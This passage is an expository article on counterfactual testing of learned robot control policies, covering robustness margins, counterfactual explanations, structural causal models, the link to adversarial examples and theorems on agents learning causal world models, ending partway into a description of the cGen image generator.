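# Counterfactual testing of robot control policies, and how it links explanation to causal inference

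## What it means to ask a robot controller a counterfactual question

A control policy, or controller, is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next, and today it is often a neural network trained on examples. Counterfactual testing takes one episode of a policy's operation, changes one specified thing about it, and establishes what the policy would have done instead. For example, would the car have braked in time if the sun had been behind it? Would the arm have reached for the right cup if the other cup had not been on the table? The answer explains a decision by identifying something it depended on. It also tests the decision by showing how small a change would have altered it. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, uses statements of the same form and is the source of much of the theory behind counterfactual testing.

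Counterfactual questions matter because nobody can tell why a trained network produces a given action by inspecting its weights. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that current policies for robot arms remain highly sensitive to object pose, lighting, the wording of instructions and irrelevant features of the scene, and that their designers may be unable to foresee the resulting failures.

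### A policy in a closed loop

One example is the simulated car with automatic emergency braking described in full in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). Its state consists of two numbers, the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the speed v. The policy's observation consists of v and a camera frame of 32 by 32 pixels, but not d. The policy is made up of two neural networks. One estimates the distance from the frame, and the other turns that estimate and the speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark for robot arms, defines a policy more generally as π: O → A, a map from observations to actions.

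Twenty times a second the command acts on the car (in metres and seconds):

d ← d − 0.05 v

v ← v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

At 20 metres per second, the car travels one metre between frames, and full braking slows it by about 0.4 metres per second in that time. It therefore needs a little over 25 metres to stop.

The new distance produces a new frame, which produces a new command, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is the closed loop. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes it as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(P(sₜ))), where P is the camera, C the controller and f the physics. Because of this loop, a policy's accuracy on single images is a poor guide to how well it drives. One misjudged frame may do no harm, since the next arrives a twentieth of a second later, but if the misjudgement persists, the car has a metre less road ahead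 of it with each frame.

### How control engineers measure robustness

In control engineering, robustness is how far conditions can change before a controller stops meeting its requirement. The classical measures are the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the real machine's response to commands can exceed the response in the designer's model before the loop becomes unstable, so that oscillations grow instead of dying away. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

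*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) analyses a machine with the transfer function 1/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) and a controller that multiplies the error by 25. If the true gain is g times the modelled one, the loop is stable when all the roots of s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10 + 25g have negative real parts, which requires 10 × 10 to exceed 10 + 25g. The gain margin is therefore 3.6. The phase margin is 29.1 degrees at 1.78 radians per second, equivalent to a delay of about 0.29 seconds. The loop meets the typical gain requirement of a factor of two but not the typical phase requirement of 45 degrees.

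Real machines differ from their models in gain and phase at once, and Seiler and colleagues show a loop that has respectable margins for each but becomes unstable when both change slightly together. To account for this, they use the disk margin, which lets gain and phase vary together. The calculation also constructs the smallest perturbation that destabilises the loop, which answers the counterfactual question of what minimal change would have made this working controller fail.

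A related approach is to assume that disturbances such as gusts or sensor noise stay within a known bound, and to seek a guarantee that covers every disturbance within it. This can yield limits that hold for any controller. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a cart that balances a pole in view of a camera. Near the upright position, the worst-case amplification of sensor noise grows at least as fast as one over the height of the highest visible point on the pole, whatever the controller. When Xu and colleagues hid more of the pole, their learned controllers needed more training data and balanced worse, much as the theory predicts. They had to establish this by experiment because theory of this kind was far less developed for controllers that learn from pixels.

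A single run also has a signed score, which Geng and colleagues use. The score is negative if the run broke its requirement and zero or positive if the run met it, and its size shows by how much.

### Why cameras and neural networks get in the way

Classical margins are calculated from a transfer function, which describes the whole control loop with linear equations. A deep network is not linear, and no equation maps "12 metres away, in drizzle" to the pixels a camera would record. Methods that assume bounded disturbances are not much more useful here, because someone has to supply the bound. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) points out that the errors of learned perception, unlike textbook sensor noise, can be highly biased and can depend on the state. A distance estimate might usually be accurate but be ten metres off at dusk.

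One approach is to replace the camera with a learned model that draws an image for each state, and then calculate every state the car could reach. Akinwande and colleagues did this for the braking car, dividing its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With grayscale images, they classified every cell. They found that 6,536 are safe and 3,464 contain at least one starting state that leads to a crash. The equations above show that in just under a third of the grid, the car starts too close and too fast for even full braking to prevent a crash, so the controller did not cause most of these failures. The calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours. With colour images, they had classified just over 80% of the cells after 550 GPU-hours and expected the full calculation to take about 3,600.

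That is what it took for a system described by two numbers and images of roughly a thousand pixels. The guarantee covers only the stand-in camera. No formal result ties it to the camera it replaces, and the training images came from a simulator. At these rates, a similar guarantee for a robot arm with several cameras, a cluttered table and instructions in English looks far out of reach.

### The query and its two directions

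A counterfactual query is about one particular episode, so its answer gives no guarantee over all cases. The query changes one stated thing in that episode and holds constant everything the change does not affect. Structural causal models, which are sets of equations describing how each variable arises from its causes, make "does not affect" precise.

A tester can alter either the policy's input or the world it acts in, whether real or simulated. In an input edit, for example, the tester repaints the obstacle in a single frame so that it looks closer, then records the new braking command. In an intervention, the tester moves the obstacle five metres closer and lets the episode run, so that every later frame, command and speed changes too. An input edit shows what the policy responds to, but only an intervention shows whether the car would have crashed.

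*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 8,000 interventions of this kind for simulated robot arms. Each case runs twice, with identical actions until the arm nears its target. One run then continues undisturbed, while in the other the target moves, the camera shifts, an obstacle appears or some other single thing changes. Because the two runs share the same history, the researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the change.

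What sort of change to make is a separate choice, and the literature contrasts three:

- Random noise disturbs the input without aim, like grain in a photograph. It tests whether a controller tolerates poor sensing, and no single noisy pixel means anything.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The change is aimed, but it need not correspond to anything that could happen in front of the camera.
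- A realistic counterfactual changes something with a meaning in the task, such as the position of an obstacle, and the result is a scene that could exist.

Researchers disagree about how sharply the last two differ, but the choice between them has practical consequences. In *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) compared three controllers that looked similar under random noise but differed clearly under realistic changes to the scene.

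A counterfactual question can also start from either a success or a failure. Suppose the braking car starts 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, brakes fully throughout and stops with about four metres to spare. One can ask how small a change would have caused a collision, and the answer is an obstacle about four and a half metres closer. Suppose that on another run the car brakes late and hits the obstacle. One can then ask how small a change would have prevented the collision. If half a metre more road would have been enough, the controller was nearly right, but if it needed 30 metres more, it was far from right. A small "counterfactual distance" is therefore a bad sign after a success and a good sign after a failure, and anyone who reads the distance without checking which outcome it started from can get the result backwards.

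Smith and Ramamoorthy treat a controller as more robust if a smaller repair corrects its failure. This is reasonable up to a point, but a controller whose commands change sharply with small changes in the image will be easy to repair and just as easy to break. A small repair is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems until someone has also asked how small a change would make a working controller fail.

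The LIBERO-MAX results include flips in both directions. MolmoAct2, the policy with the highest success rate after the changes, kept 5,091 of its successes and lost 1,336, while in 264 cases the change turned a failure into a success. Zhang and colleagues fixed their changes in advance, so these figures measure how often a given change flips the outcome, not how small a change would have been enough to flip it.

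"Robust" here describes the controller under test, but in the literature on counterfactual explanations it often describes the explanation. For example, a lender may tell an applicant what to change in order to get a loan, then retrain its scoring model. The explanation is robust if the advice still works after retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found that on one dataset 94% of a method's explanations remained valid after small changes to the model's parameters, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random start. This is a problem for lenders, but it differs from what a robot test examines, because the test holds the policy fixed and varies the world.

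### Brittle and unintended behaviour

A policy is brittle if it fails after an ordinary change that leaves the task doable. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put mirrors around a Franka robot arm. The arm ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a policy that is built on a vision-language model and maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Over four tasks, the arm succeeded in 77.5% of trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror beside the workspace and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. In block stacking, it succeeded in eight of ten trials without a mirror and in none on the mirrored tabletop.

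An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so in simulation the researchers replaced mirrors with plain panels of the same shape. In 120 matched pairs with two mirrors, one policy failed only with the mirrors in 42 pairs and only with the panels in three, which suggests that the reflections caused the difference. The researchers had no such control for the mirrored tabletop, where the arm did worst.

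How brittle a policy is depends on the kind of change. In LIBERO-MAX, the policy X-VLA lost 52 percentage points when the target or its destination moved, but only about one point when appearance and clutter changed. A single robustness figure for X-VLA would hide this difference.

Unintended behaviour is a different fault, in which the action depends on the wrong thing, whether or not the outcome looks right. The cause is often a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right action in training but should not determine it. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a real arm with two camera positions, each always paired with its own instruction. When they swapped the instructions, the arm tended to do the task it had learned for that camera position. It completed the instructed task in only 20% of these trials. After training that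 included a third object, seen from both positions, it succeeded in 75%, and the shortcut behaviour disappeared.

Testing on the original pairings could not have exposed this, because the viewpoint and the instruction always agreed. The test that exposed it changed something that should have changed the action, but the action stayed the same. A policy's action should stay the same only when the change is irrelevant. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on this principle. A policy has to keep the same action when a distractor appears off its path and respond when the instruction names a different object, so a policy that ignores its input scores zero.

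Researchers ask controllers counterfactual questions in several ways. Some train image generators to draw a scene in which a robot that failed would have succeeded. For controllers that act on a few measured numbers, others use exact search to find the nearest input that changes the action. In simulators, researchers remove objects from a scene that ended in a crash until the crash no longer happens. For policies that follow instructions, they run pairs of tests that differ in one word or object. A few groups have also used physical robots to check the predicted effects of editing a scene. Accident records provide a different kind of evidence, because nobody can rerun the crash. Researchers also test whether counterfactual explanations help people find faults.

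## Theory: how explanation, causation and robustness are connected

The controller of a rover driving towards a wall receives two readings, the speed v in metres per second and the distance d to the wall in metres. It brakes whenever 3v − d is above 0. When v is 1 and d is 5, 3v − d is −2, so the rover drives on. An engineer can explain this decision by finding the smallest change to the readings that would have made the rover brake. The size of that change is also a measure of robustness, because it shows how much error the decision can tolerate.

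### The smallest change that flips a decision

The rover is on the verge of braking wherever 3v − d equals 0. On a plot of speed against distance these states form a straight line, the decision boundary. The shortest path from (1, 5) to the line meets it at v = 1.6 and d = 4.8, and its length is

|3 × 1 − 5| / √(3² + 1²) = 2/√10 ≈ 0.63

The smallest change in the readings that would bring the rover to the point of braking gives both an explanation and a measure of robustness. The counterfactual explanation is that the rover would have been about to brake at a speed of 1.6 and a distance of 4.8. The size of the change measures robustness, because errors in the two readings cannot make the rover brake unless their combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds 0.63. The disk margin of classical control comes from a similar search over gain and phase.

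Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this search into a general method of explanation. They wanted to help people affected by automated decisions, such as a loan applicant who would have succeeded with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Given a trained model f, an input x and a desired output y′, they look for the new input x′ that solves

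min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input. In practice, one solves for x′ with a small λ, then repeatedly raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. For the rover, f is 3v − d and y′ is 0. With λ = 1, the search stops short of the boundary, at a point where 3v − d is −0.16. With λ = 10, 3v − d is −0.016, and larger values of λ bring the answer closer still to (1.6, 4.8).

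The result is exact for a linear rule like the rover's. A neural network has a curved boundary, often in several pieces, so the search can stop at a point that is nearer than its neighbours but not the nearest of all. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The length they obtain is an upper bound on the margin, since another part of the boundary may be closer. Only an exact or exhaustive search can rule that out.

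Which braking state is nearest also depends on the units. If the rover's engineer records distance in centimetres and speed in metres per second, a change of one centimetre counts as much as a change of one metre per second. The nearest braking state is then v = 1.67 m/s, with d practically unchanged. If the engineer instead records speed in centimetres per second and distance in metres, the nearest state is d = 3.00 m, with v practically unchanged. The controller is the same in both cases, but the explanation is the speed in the first and the distance in the second.

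Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance-exam score. They looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. One student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48 had an above-average prediction. When they measured change by squared distance and restricted race to its two valid values, they got a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. They recommend instead adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of that variable in the data. With this measure, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

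This measure tends to produce explanations that change few variables. The rover's explanation changes only one. Speed alone would have to rise by 0.67, or distance alone would have to fall by 2, so the explanation changes speed unless distances in the data vary more than three times as much as speeds do.

A counterfactual explanation is easy to understand, but it may leave out variables that affect the decision. The rover's braking depends on distance whether or not the explanation mentions it. In the law-school data, the explanations included a change of race for Black students but never for white students, although the same network scored both groups. Wachter and colleagues warn that a variable's absence from an explanation is not evidence that it was irrelevant. For a robot, an explanation that mentions only lighting does not rule out that the tablecloth also affected the robot's behavior.

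### Edited readings and changed worlds

If only the speed changes and d stays at 5, the rover brakes above v = 5/3, or about 1.67. An input edit measures this threshold, which is the correct answer to a question about a faulty speedometer.

If the rover had actually been going faster, it would also have been closer to the wall. If it has driven for one second from 6 metres away, its distance from the wall is d = 6 − v. It brakes when 3v − (6 − v) > 0, or when v is above 1.5. An intervention on the speed therefore has to add 0.5 metres per second to flip the decision, while the input edit had to add 0.67.

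The joint edit to (1.6, 4.8) has a related defect. After a second at 1.6 metres per second from 6 metres away, the rover would be 4.4 metres from the wall. To be 4.8 metres away, it would have had to start from 6.4 metres, so the explanation describes a run with a different starting distance. A tester who searches over speed and starting distance, which someone could have set differently, finds the nearest flip at 1.47 metres per second and 5.88 metres, a change of length 0.49. The rover's margin is smaller by this measure because extra speed affects the decision through both the speed reading and the ground covered.

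Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignores causal links between input variables and gave two reasons for accepting this. First, an applicant checking a bank's records for mistakes wants to know the effect of one wrong entry with everything else unchanged. Second, nobody has an accurate causal model of how, say, a patient's age, body mass and number of pregnancies affect one another. The first reason also applies to robots whenever the worry is a faulty sensor. The second is much weaker for robots, since the equations of motion are well known and every physics simulator contains them.

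### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

A structural causal model makes these links explicit. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from hidden factors that the model leaves unexplained. For the rover after one second of driving, with s as the starting distance, the equations are:

d = s − v

b = 1 if 3v − d is above 0, and 0 otherwise

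Here b is the braking command, s is a factor that the rover does not record, and an operator sets v. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting v to 2 changes d, because the equation for d contains v, but it does not change s. To represent an input edit, the model needs separate variables for the readings, which normally equal the true speed and distance. The tester can then overwrite a reading without changing the true values.

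The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Whether the same rover brakes after one second at 2 metres per second has a different answer at each level. Suppose that half of its runs start 6 metres from the wall, with the operator driving at 1 metre per second, and half start 12 metres away, with the operator driving at 2 metres per second.

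- Seeing: how often do the recorded runs at that speed show braking? They never do, because those runs all started 12 metres away and still have 10 metres to go.
- Doing: how often would the rover brake if somebody set the speed to 2 in every run? It would brake in half of them. The short runs would have 4 metres left, which makes 3v − d equal to 2, and the long ones would still have 10.
- Imagining: would it have braked in this particular run, in which it drove at 1 metre per second and ended up 5 metres away? It certainly would have, because a rover that is 5 metres away after covering one metre must have started from 6.

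The probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1. Someone with only the recorded runs would see no braking at either speed and might conclude that speed makes no difference.

The last answer followed the three steps of Pearl's recipe for any counterfactual. The first is to infer the hidden factors from what happened, which gives s = 6. The second is to change the variable in question, here by setting v to 2. The third is to recompute everything downstream, which gives d = 4 and b = 1. Without the first step, the calculation would mix this run with the long ones and give one half.

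*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces the approach of Wachter and colleagues to an older philosophical account of such statements by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. In their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" holds if Q is true in the possible world most similar to ours among those where S is true. Lewis admitted that the notion of similarity was the weak spot, and the trouble with the rover's units is a numerical version of this problem. Pearl's equations remove the need for a similarity measure when somebody has already specified the change, but finding the smallest change still requires a measure of distance.

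In a counterfactual test, the causal model determines what would have happened after a given change, and the distance function ranks the changes that would have flipped the outcome.

### Why a simulator helps

The first step is the hardest in most real episodes. Subtraction was enough to recover the rover's starting distance, but a skid depends on hidden factors such as the grip under each tyre, which nobody measured.

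With a deterministic simulator, the tester does not have to infer anything, because they can reload the initial state, change one thing and run the episode again. This also works in a simulator that uses random numbers if the tester fixes its seed, the number from which the program generates all its random draws. The same gust of wind then arrives at the same moment in both runs.

A result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain what the seed contributes. Knowing the exact probability of every next state after every action is not generally enough to work out what a different action would have led to on a particular occasion. That also requires specifying the hidden randomness and how it affects the outcome of each action, except in a world where the current state and action completely determine the next state.

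Suppose a simulated rover on loose ground can brake gently or firmly, and each method works half the time. The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and gentle braking works if r is below 0.5. One programmer makes firm braking work below 0.5 as well, and another makes it work above 0.5. Success rates could not distinguish the two simulators. But after a run in which gentle braking failed, a rerun with the same seed shows firm braking failing in the first simulator and working in the second. Reusing the seed gives an exact answer for the simulator being tested, but part of that answer may reflect a programming choice that nobody checked against real ground.

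Fixing the seed can also fail when the tester's change uses up random draws. If the tester adds a pedestrian who moves at random, every later draw goes to a different event, and the wind changes along with the pedestrian. Giving each source of randomness its own seed avoids this. Many robot policies also sample their actions at random, so that sampling needs its own seed too. LIBERO-MAX deals with part of the problem by replaying identical actions in its paired runs up to the moment of the change.

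### Decisions that follow one another

A causal model of a whole episode repeats the closed loop's equations for the camera, the policy and the physics at every time step. The policy is the one equation among these that the tester can run on any input.

To extend the rover's model in this way, suppose the controller decides once a second and each braking command takes 0.5 metres per second off the speed for the following second. In the actual run, at 1 metre per second, the rover drives until it is 2 metres from the wall, brakes twice and stops with half a metre to spare. If it had been travelling at 2 metres per second, it would have begun to brake three seconds earlier and still hit the wall.

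The questions "why did it not brake?" and "why did it not crash?" therefore have different answers, even within one run. The decision after the first second changes at a speed just above 1.5, while the outcome changes just above 1.8. Between those speeds the rover brakes early and stops safely, so a tester who counts changed commands as failures would report a weakness that does not exist. The margin of 0.63 and its variants describe only a single command.

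Researchers often draw models of this kind as causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with separate symbols for decisions, for the utility (the score that the agent tries to raise) and for everything else. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that even a long sequential task fits into a diagram with a single decision, with the choice of policy as the decision and the total reward as the utility. This is convenient for proofs, but individual braking commands no longer appear in the diagram, so explaining one requires the version with every time step written out.

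### Is a counterfactual explanation an adversarial example?

Researchers who attack image classifiers were familiar with the minimisation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. To make a classifier mislabel a photograph, they also look for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen output. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged the similarity and described the result of one such attack as "a counterfactual by a different name".

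If counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing, such explanations are of little use for camera-based robots. A search for the smallest image change that alters the robot's action usually finds a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Knowing that the robot would have braked if those pixels had been slightly different doesn't explain why it failed to brake.

Wachter and colleagues wrote that, in practice, adversarial attacks differ from good explanations in two ways. Attacks typically make tiny changes to many variables rather than changing only a few, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real photographs. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that the two are formally equivalent. According to Freiesleben, Browne and Swift reason that a poorly chosen distance measure only makes a counterfactual less relevant,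 and that unrealistic inputs cannot be what defines an attack, because people have carried out attacks with physical objects. In their view, it matters whether the inputs mean anything to people, as income does and the brightness of one pixel does not.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. They identified conditions under which the methods are equivalent, derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be, and checked the bounds on several real datasets. The results settle much about how the algorithms relate, but not whether the two concepts are the same, because a point that both kinds of method return can be an error in one setting and a correct decision in another.

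Freiesleben builds his reply on that possibility. Even if a classifier is always right, one can take a handwritten 3 and look for the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, which might be a similar-looking 9. That 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example, because the classifier has labelled it correctly. Freiesleben's definition requires an adversarial example to be mislabelled, while a counterfactual may be labelled correctly or incorrectly.

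If 3v − d above 0 is exactly the rule the rover's designers wanted for braking, then braking just past (1.6, 4.8) is correct and the rover has no adversarial examples. But if the rover has to estimate d from a camera image, a faint pattern in the pixels could lower the estimate from 5 metres to 2.9. The rover would then brake, although the wall has not moved and the right action is still to drive on.

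The definition also explains why searches over images produce so many errors. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and photographs of different things lie far apart in it. A small change that alters the label will therefore probably produce an input unlike the training data, where the model's output is unreliable. When the input is a handful of measured quantities, less of the space is unlike the training data, so the same search more often returns a sensible case.

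Freiesleben adds a smaller difference. An attacker can use an input that has been altered somewhat more than necessary, and may even prefer one because such inputs often work against other models too. But an explanation that is longer than necessary can mention things that had no effect. A listener who is told that the rover would have braked at a higher speed and with a red wall may wrongly conclude that the colour mattered.

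Realism does not separate the two concepts by definition, since a sticker on a road sign is also real, but it does affect whether a tester can label the correct response. An image that no camera could record has no correct braking command, so a tester cannot say whether the robot's response to it was a mistake. Labels for controllers need some care even in realistic scenes, because several actions may be acceptable in the same state. For example, braking a second early is usually harmless. A tester can instead check whether the run as a whole met its requirement.

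A realistic scene in which the robot does the wrong thing is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example if it is close enough to the original scene. One example is a scene with a shadow that the rover mistakes for a wall. Testers most want to find these cases, and for testing it matters little which field's software finds them.

### What a robust policy must have learned

So far, the tester has used a causal model. A separate line of theory concerns whether the policy itself must contain one.

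Control theorists have long suspected that every good controller must model the system it controls. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is reputed to prove this, but Richens and Everitt object that it guarantees only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. A function that returns the same action in every state would meet that condition.

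Their own theorem is about agents that cope with changes in their environment. It treats each change as an intervention, which may fix a variable, shift its value or apply one of several such changes at random. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of these interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that influences the score. It is exact if the agent is optimal. For small regret, its error grows in proportion to the regret, so weak causal links may be missing.

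The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, by Ceriscioli and Mohan, gives a small numerical example of the technique, whose numbers fit the following story. A robot has to put on soft or hard wheels before it sees the ground. Soft wheels suit slippery ground and hard wheels suit firm ground, and the robot scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The ground is slippery with probability 0.7 after rain and 0.1 in dry weather. An outsider does not know these probabilities but can announce a change to the environment and watch which wheels the robot picks.

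1. The outsider announces that it will certainly rain, and the robot picks soft wheels.
2. The outsider announces that somebody will lay a firm surface, and the robot picks hard wheels.
3. The outsider announces a lottery, with rain at probability q and the firm surface otherwise. The ground will then be slippery with probability 0.7q, so an optimal robot picks soft wheels only while 0.7q is above one half.
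4. The outsider varies q and sees the choice switch at 5/7. Dividing one half by 5/7 gives 0.7, the probability that rain makes the ground slippery.

The outsider repeats the procedure for dry weather, this time mixing it with a surface that is certainly slippery, and finds a switch at 5/9. In dry weather, then, the ground is firm with probability 0.9 and slippery with probability 0.1. Since the probability of slippery ground in rain was 0.7, rain affects the ground, and the outsider has learned both the causal link and its strength without ever seeing rain or ground. Richens and Everitt repeat this for each variable in turn, holding the others fixed, until they have the whole graph.

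The outsider's procedure closely resembles the search at the start of this section. Both involve changing something until the decision flips, then learning from where it flipped. A tester uses the flips to learn what the policy responds to. In the theorem, they also reveal the structure of the world, because an agent can have all its flips in the right places only if it responds to the right things in the right proportions.

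The result is striking because passive observation is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions, but it is easy to overstate. Richens and Everitt assume that the outsider knows all the variables and the scoring rule, and that the agent copes with changes to every variable. They exclude some finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable alters the spread of the score but never its average. "Contains a causal model" means that the outsider can recover the model from the agent's decisions, even if the network doesn't store it in any recognisable form.

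Current robot policies fall far short of the theorem's main condition, which is low regret under a wide range of changes. X-VLA's success rate collapsed when the target or its destination moved, so the theorem gives no reason to credit it with a causal model. The contrapositive is more useful. If a policy's flips imply a wrong causal model, the policy must do badly under some change, though the theorem does not identify which one. The arm that had learned to choose its task by camera position was an example of this.

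Richens and Everitt also assume that a decision does not affect the other variables that determine the score. The choice of wheels meets this assumption because it does not alter the weather or the ground, and labelling a photograph meets it too. Robots do not satisfy this assumption when they act on their surroundings. For example, when a rover brakes, it changes its distance from the wall, which determines whether it crashes. Richens and Everitt state that most control tasks fall outside their theorem for this reason, though they expected that it could be extended.

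Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that this result holds in a version for agents whose actions affect their environment. One of their examples is a robot in an industrial plant, and they also apply the result to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. In the workshop version of the work, an outsider who wants to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions must already know which variables the action affects directly and with what probabilities, and must have access to the optimal decision under every shift. The direct effects are easy to measure for the brakes of a rover on a flat floor, but much harder for a gripper closing on a bag of crisps.

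### Agents that pursue many goals

A follow-up by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*, offers another way to apply the theory to robots. It allows actions to change the environment from the start, and it requires the agent to cope with new goals in the same environment rather than with new environments. The outsider recovers a world model in a narrow sense, the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

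The method again depends on a switch. Suppose that a rover crosses a patch of gravel without getting stuck with probability 0.7. The outsider tells it to attempt the crossing ten times and either succeed at most k times or succeed more than k times. The rover must commit to one of these two goals with its first action. "More than k" is the better choice for k up to 6, and "at most k" is better from 7 upwards. The outsider can therefore infer that the probability is about 0.7 from where the rover switches as k increases.

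Let P be the true probability of a transition, n the greatest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its worst shortfall in success rate relative to the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent handles 51 sub-goals with a shortfall of no more than 10%, a transition probability of 0.5 can be estimated from it to within about 0.11. With 1,001 sub-goals and the same shortfall, the error falls to 0.024. Richens and colleagues show that no procedure can recover anything about the transitions from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if the agent is optimal. The theorem also doesn't cover the rover in the running example, because the rover has one fixed rule and nobody can give it a new goal.

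The method was also tested on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved with the length of the goals at about the rate that the theorem gives. These results may not hold for an arm with cameras, because the theorem and the experiment both assume that the agent sees the entire state.

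A robot needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than with new environments. If it has learned that wet floors and poor grip go together, and how both develop after each of its actions, it can plan for any goal without knowing whether the water causes the poor grip or the other way round. The direction of causation matters once somebody intervenes on one of the two, for instance by laying a rubber mat over the wet floor. A policy that does well on many instructions can therefore still fail when the scene changes, so new goals and new environments need separate tests.

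Two papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they see only in part. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn its environment, but the model an outsider can extract is less accurate. Nayebi replaces the limit on the agent's worst performance with a limit on its average performance, which is closer to what benchmarks measure. He also finds that an agent that sees only part of its environment must keep some memory that distinguishes histories with different futures. Even then, an outsider may be unable to recover the underlying physics, because different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations.

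What Nayebi recovers from a competent agent can be used to predict the effects of actions, which Pearl calls "doing". Unless the world is deterministic, it is generally not enough to determine what would have happened under a different action, which Pearl calls "imagining", even if the agent is optimal on every test. From a perfect policy for braking on loose ground, we could therefore learn how often firm braking works there, but we might still not know whether it would have worked on the one occasion when gentle braking failed.

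## Generated images that show what would have let the robot succeed

When the input is a camera image, a search for the smallest change that alters the output usually finds a faint pattern in the pixels, which gives an engineer no useful information. Counterfactual testing of a camera-based controller therefore requires an image of the changed scene. A person can draw it by hand, or a neural network can learn to generate it. Smith and Ramamoorthy tried both in 2020.

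### Painting out a barrier

The manual attempt involved a Husky, a four-wheeled robot that inspects a simulated oil rig. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis*, recorded an operator driving it around four areas of the rig and used the recordings to train networks to predict where the robot would go next. Each network received the robot's velocities and a 100 by 100 pixel overhead view centred on the robot. It returned ten numbers describing the robot's position at several moments over the next five seconds. A conventional controller then steered towards those positions, so the network in effect chose the route.

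To find out which parts of the picture mattered, they covered one patch at a time with a black square the size of the robot and measured how far the predicted positions moved. The resulting heat map shows which objects influence the route. But the black squares are unlike anything a robot would see on an oil rig, and the map does not show what the robot would have done if an object had been absent.

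Smith and Ramamoorthy trained the network on extra drives in which obstacles blocked the way. Whenever a green barrier closed the passage, the operator had turned the robot around, and the network learned to predict the same U-turn. When the operator painted the barrier out of the input image, the network predicted that the robot would keep going, so they concluded that the barrier was responsible for the U-turn. The operator could also draw other obstacles in front of the robot to see which ones would let it through.

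This is hard to dispute as a claim about the network, because the network is a fixed function and its two inputs differed only where the barrier had been. But the edit changed only the network's input, and the new route was only a prediction, so the result doesn't establish that the robot would have reached the far end of the passage.

The painting was easy because the floor looked plain and consistent from the overhead camera. Smith and Ramamoorthy noted that other views would need software that can remove an object and fill in the background. A larger difficulty is that the operator has to guess what to change. With ten objects in view, there are 1,023 ways to remove one or more of them, and moving objects adds more possibilities.

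### How cGen draws the change

Smith and Ramamoorthy then replaced the operator with a neural network called cGen. The user supplies an image on which the controller fails and the output the controller should have given. cGen generates a modified version of the image meant to make the controller give that output.

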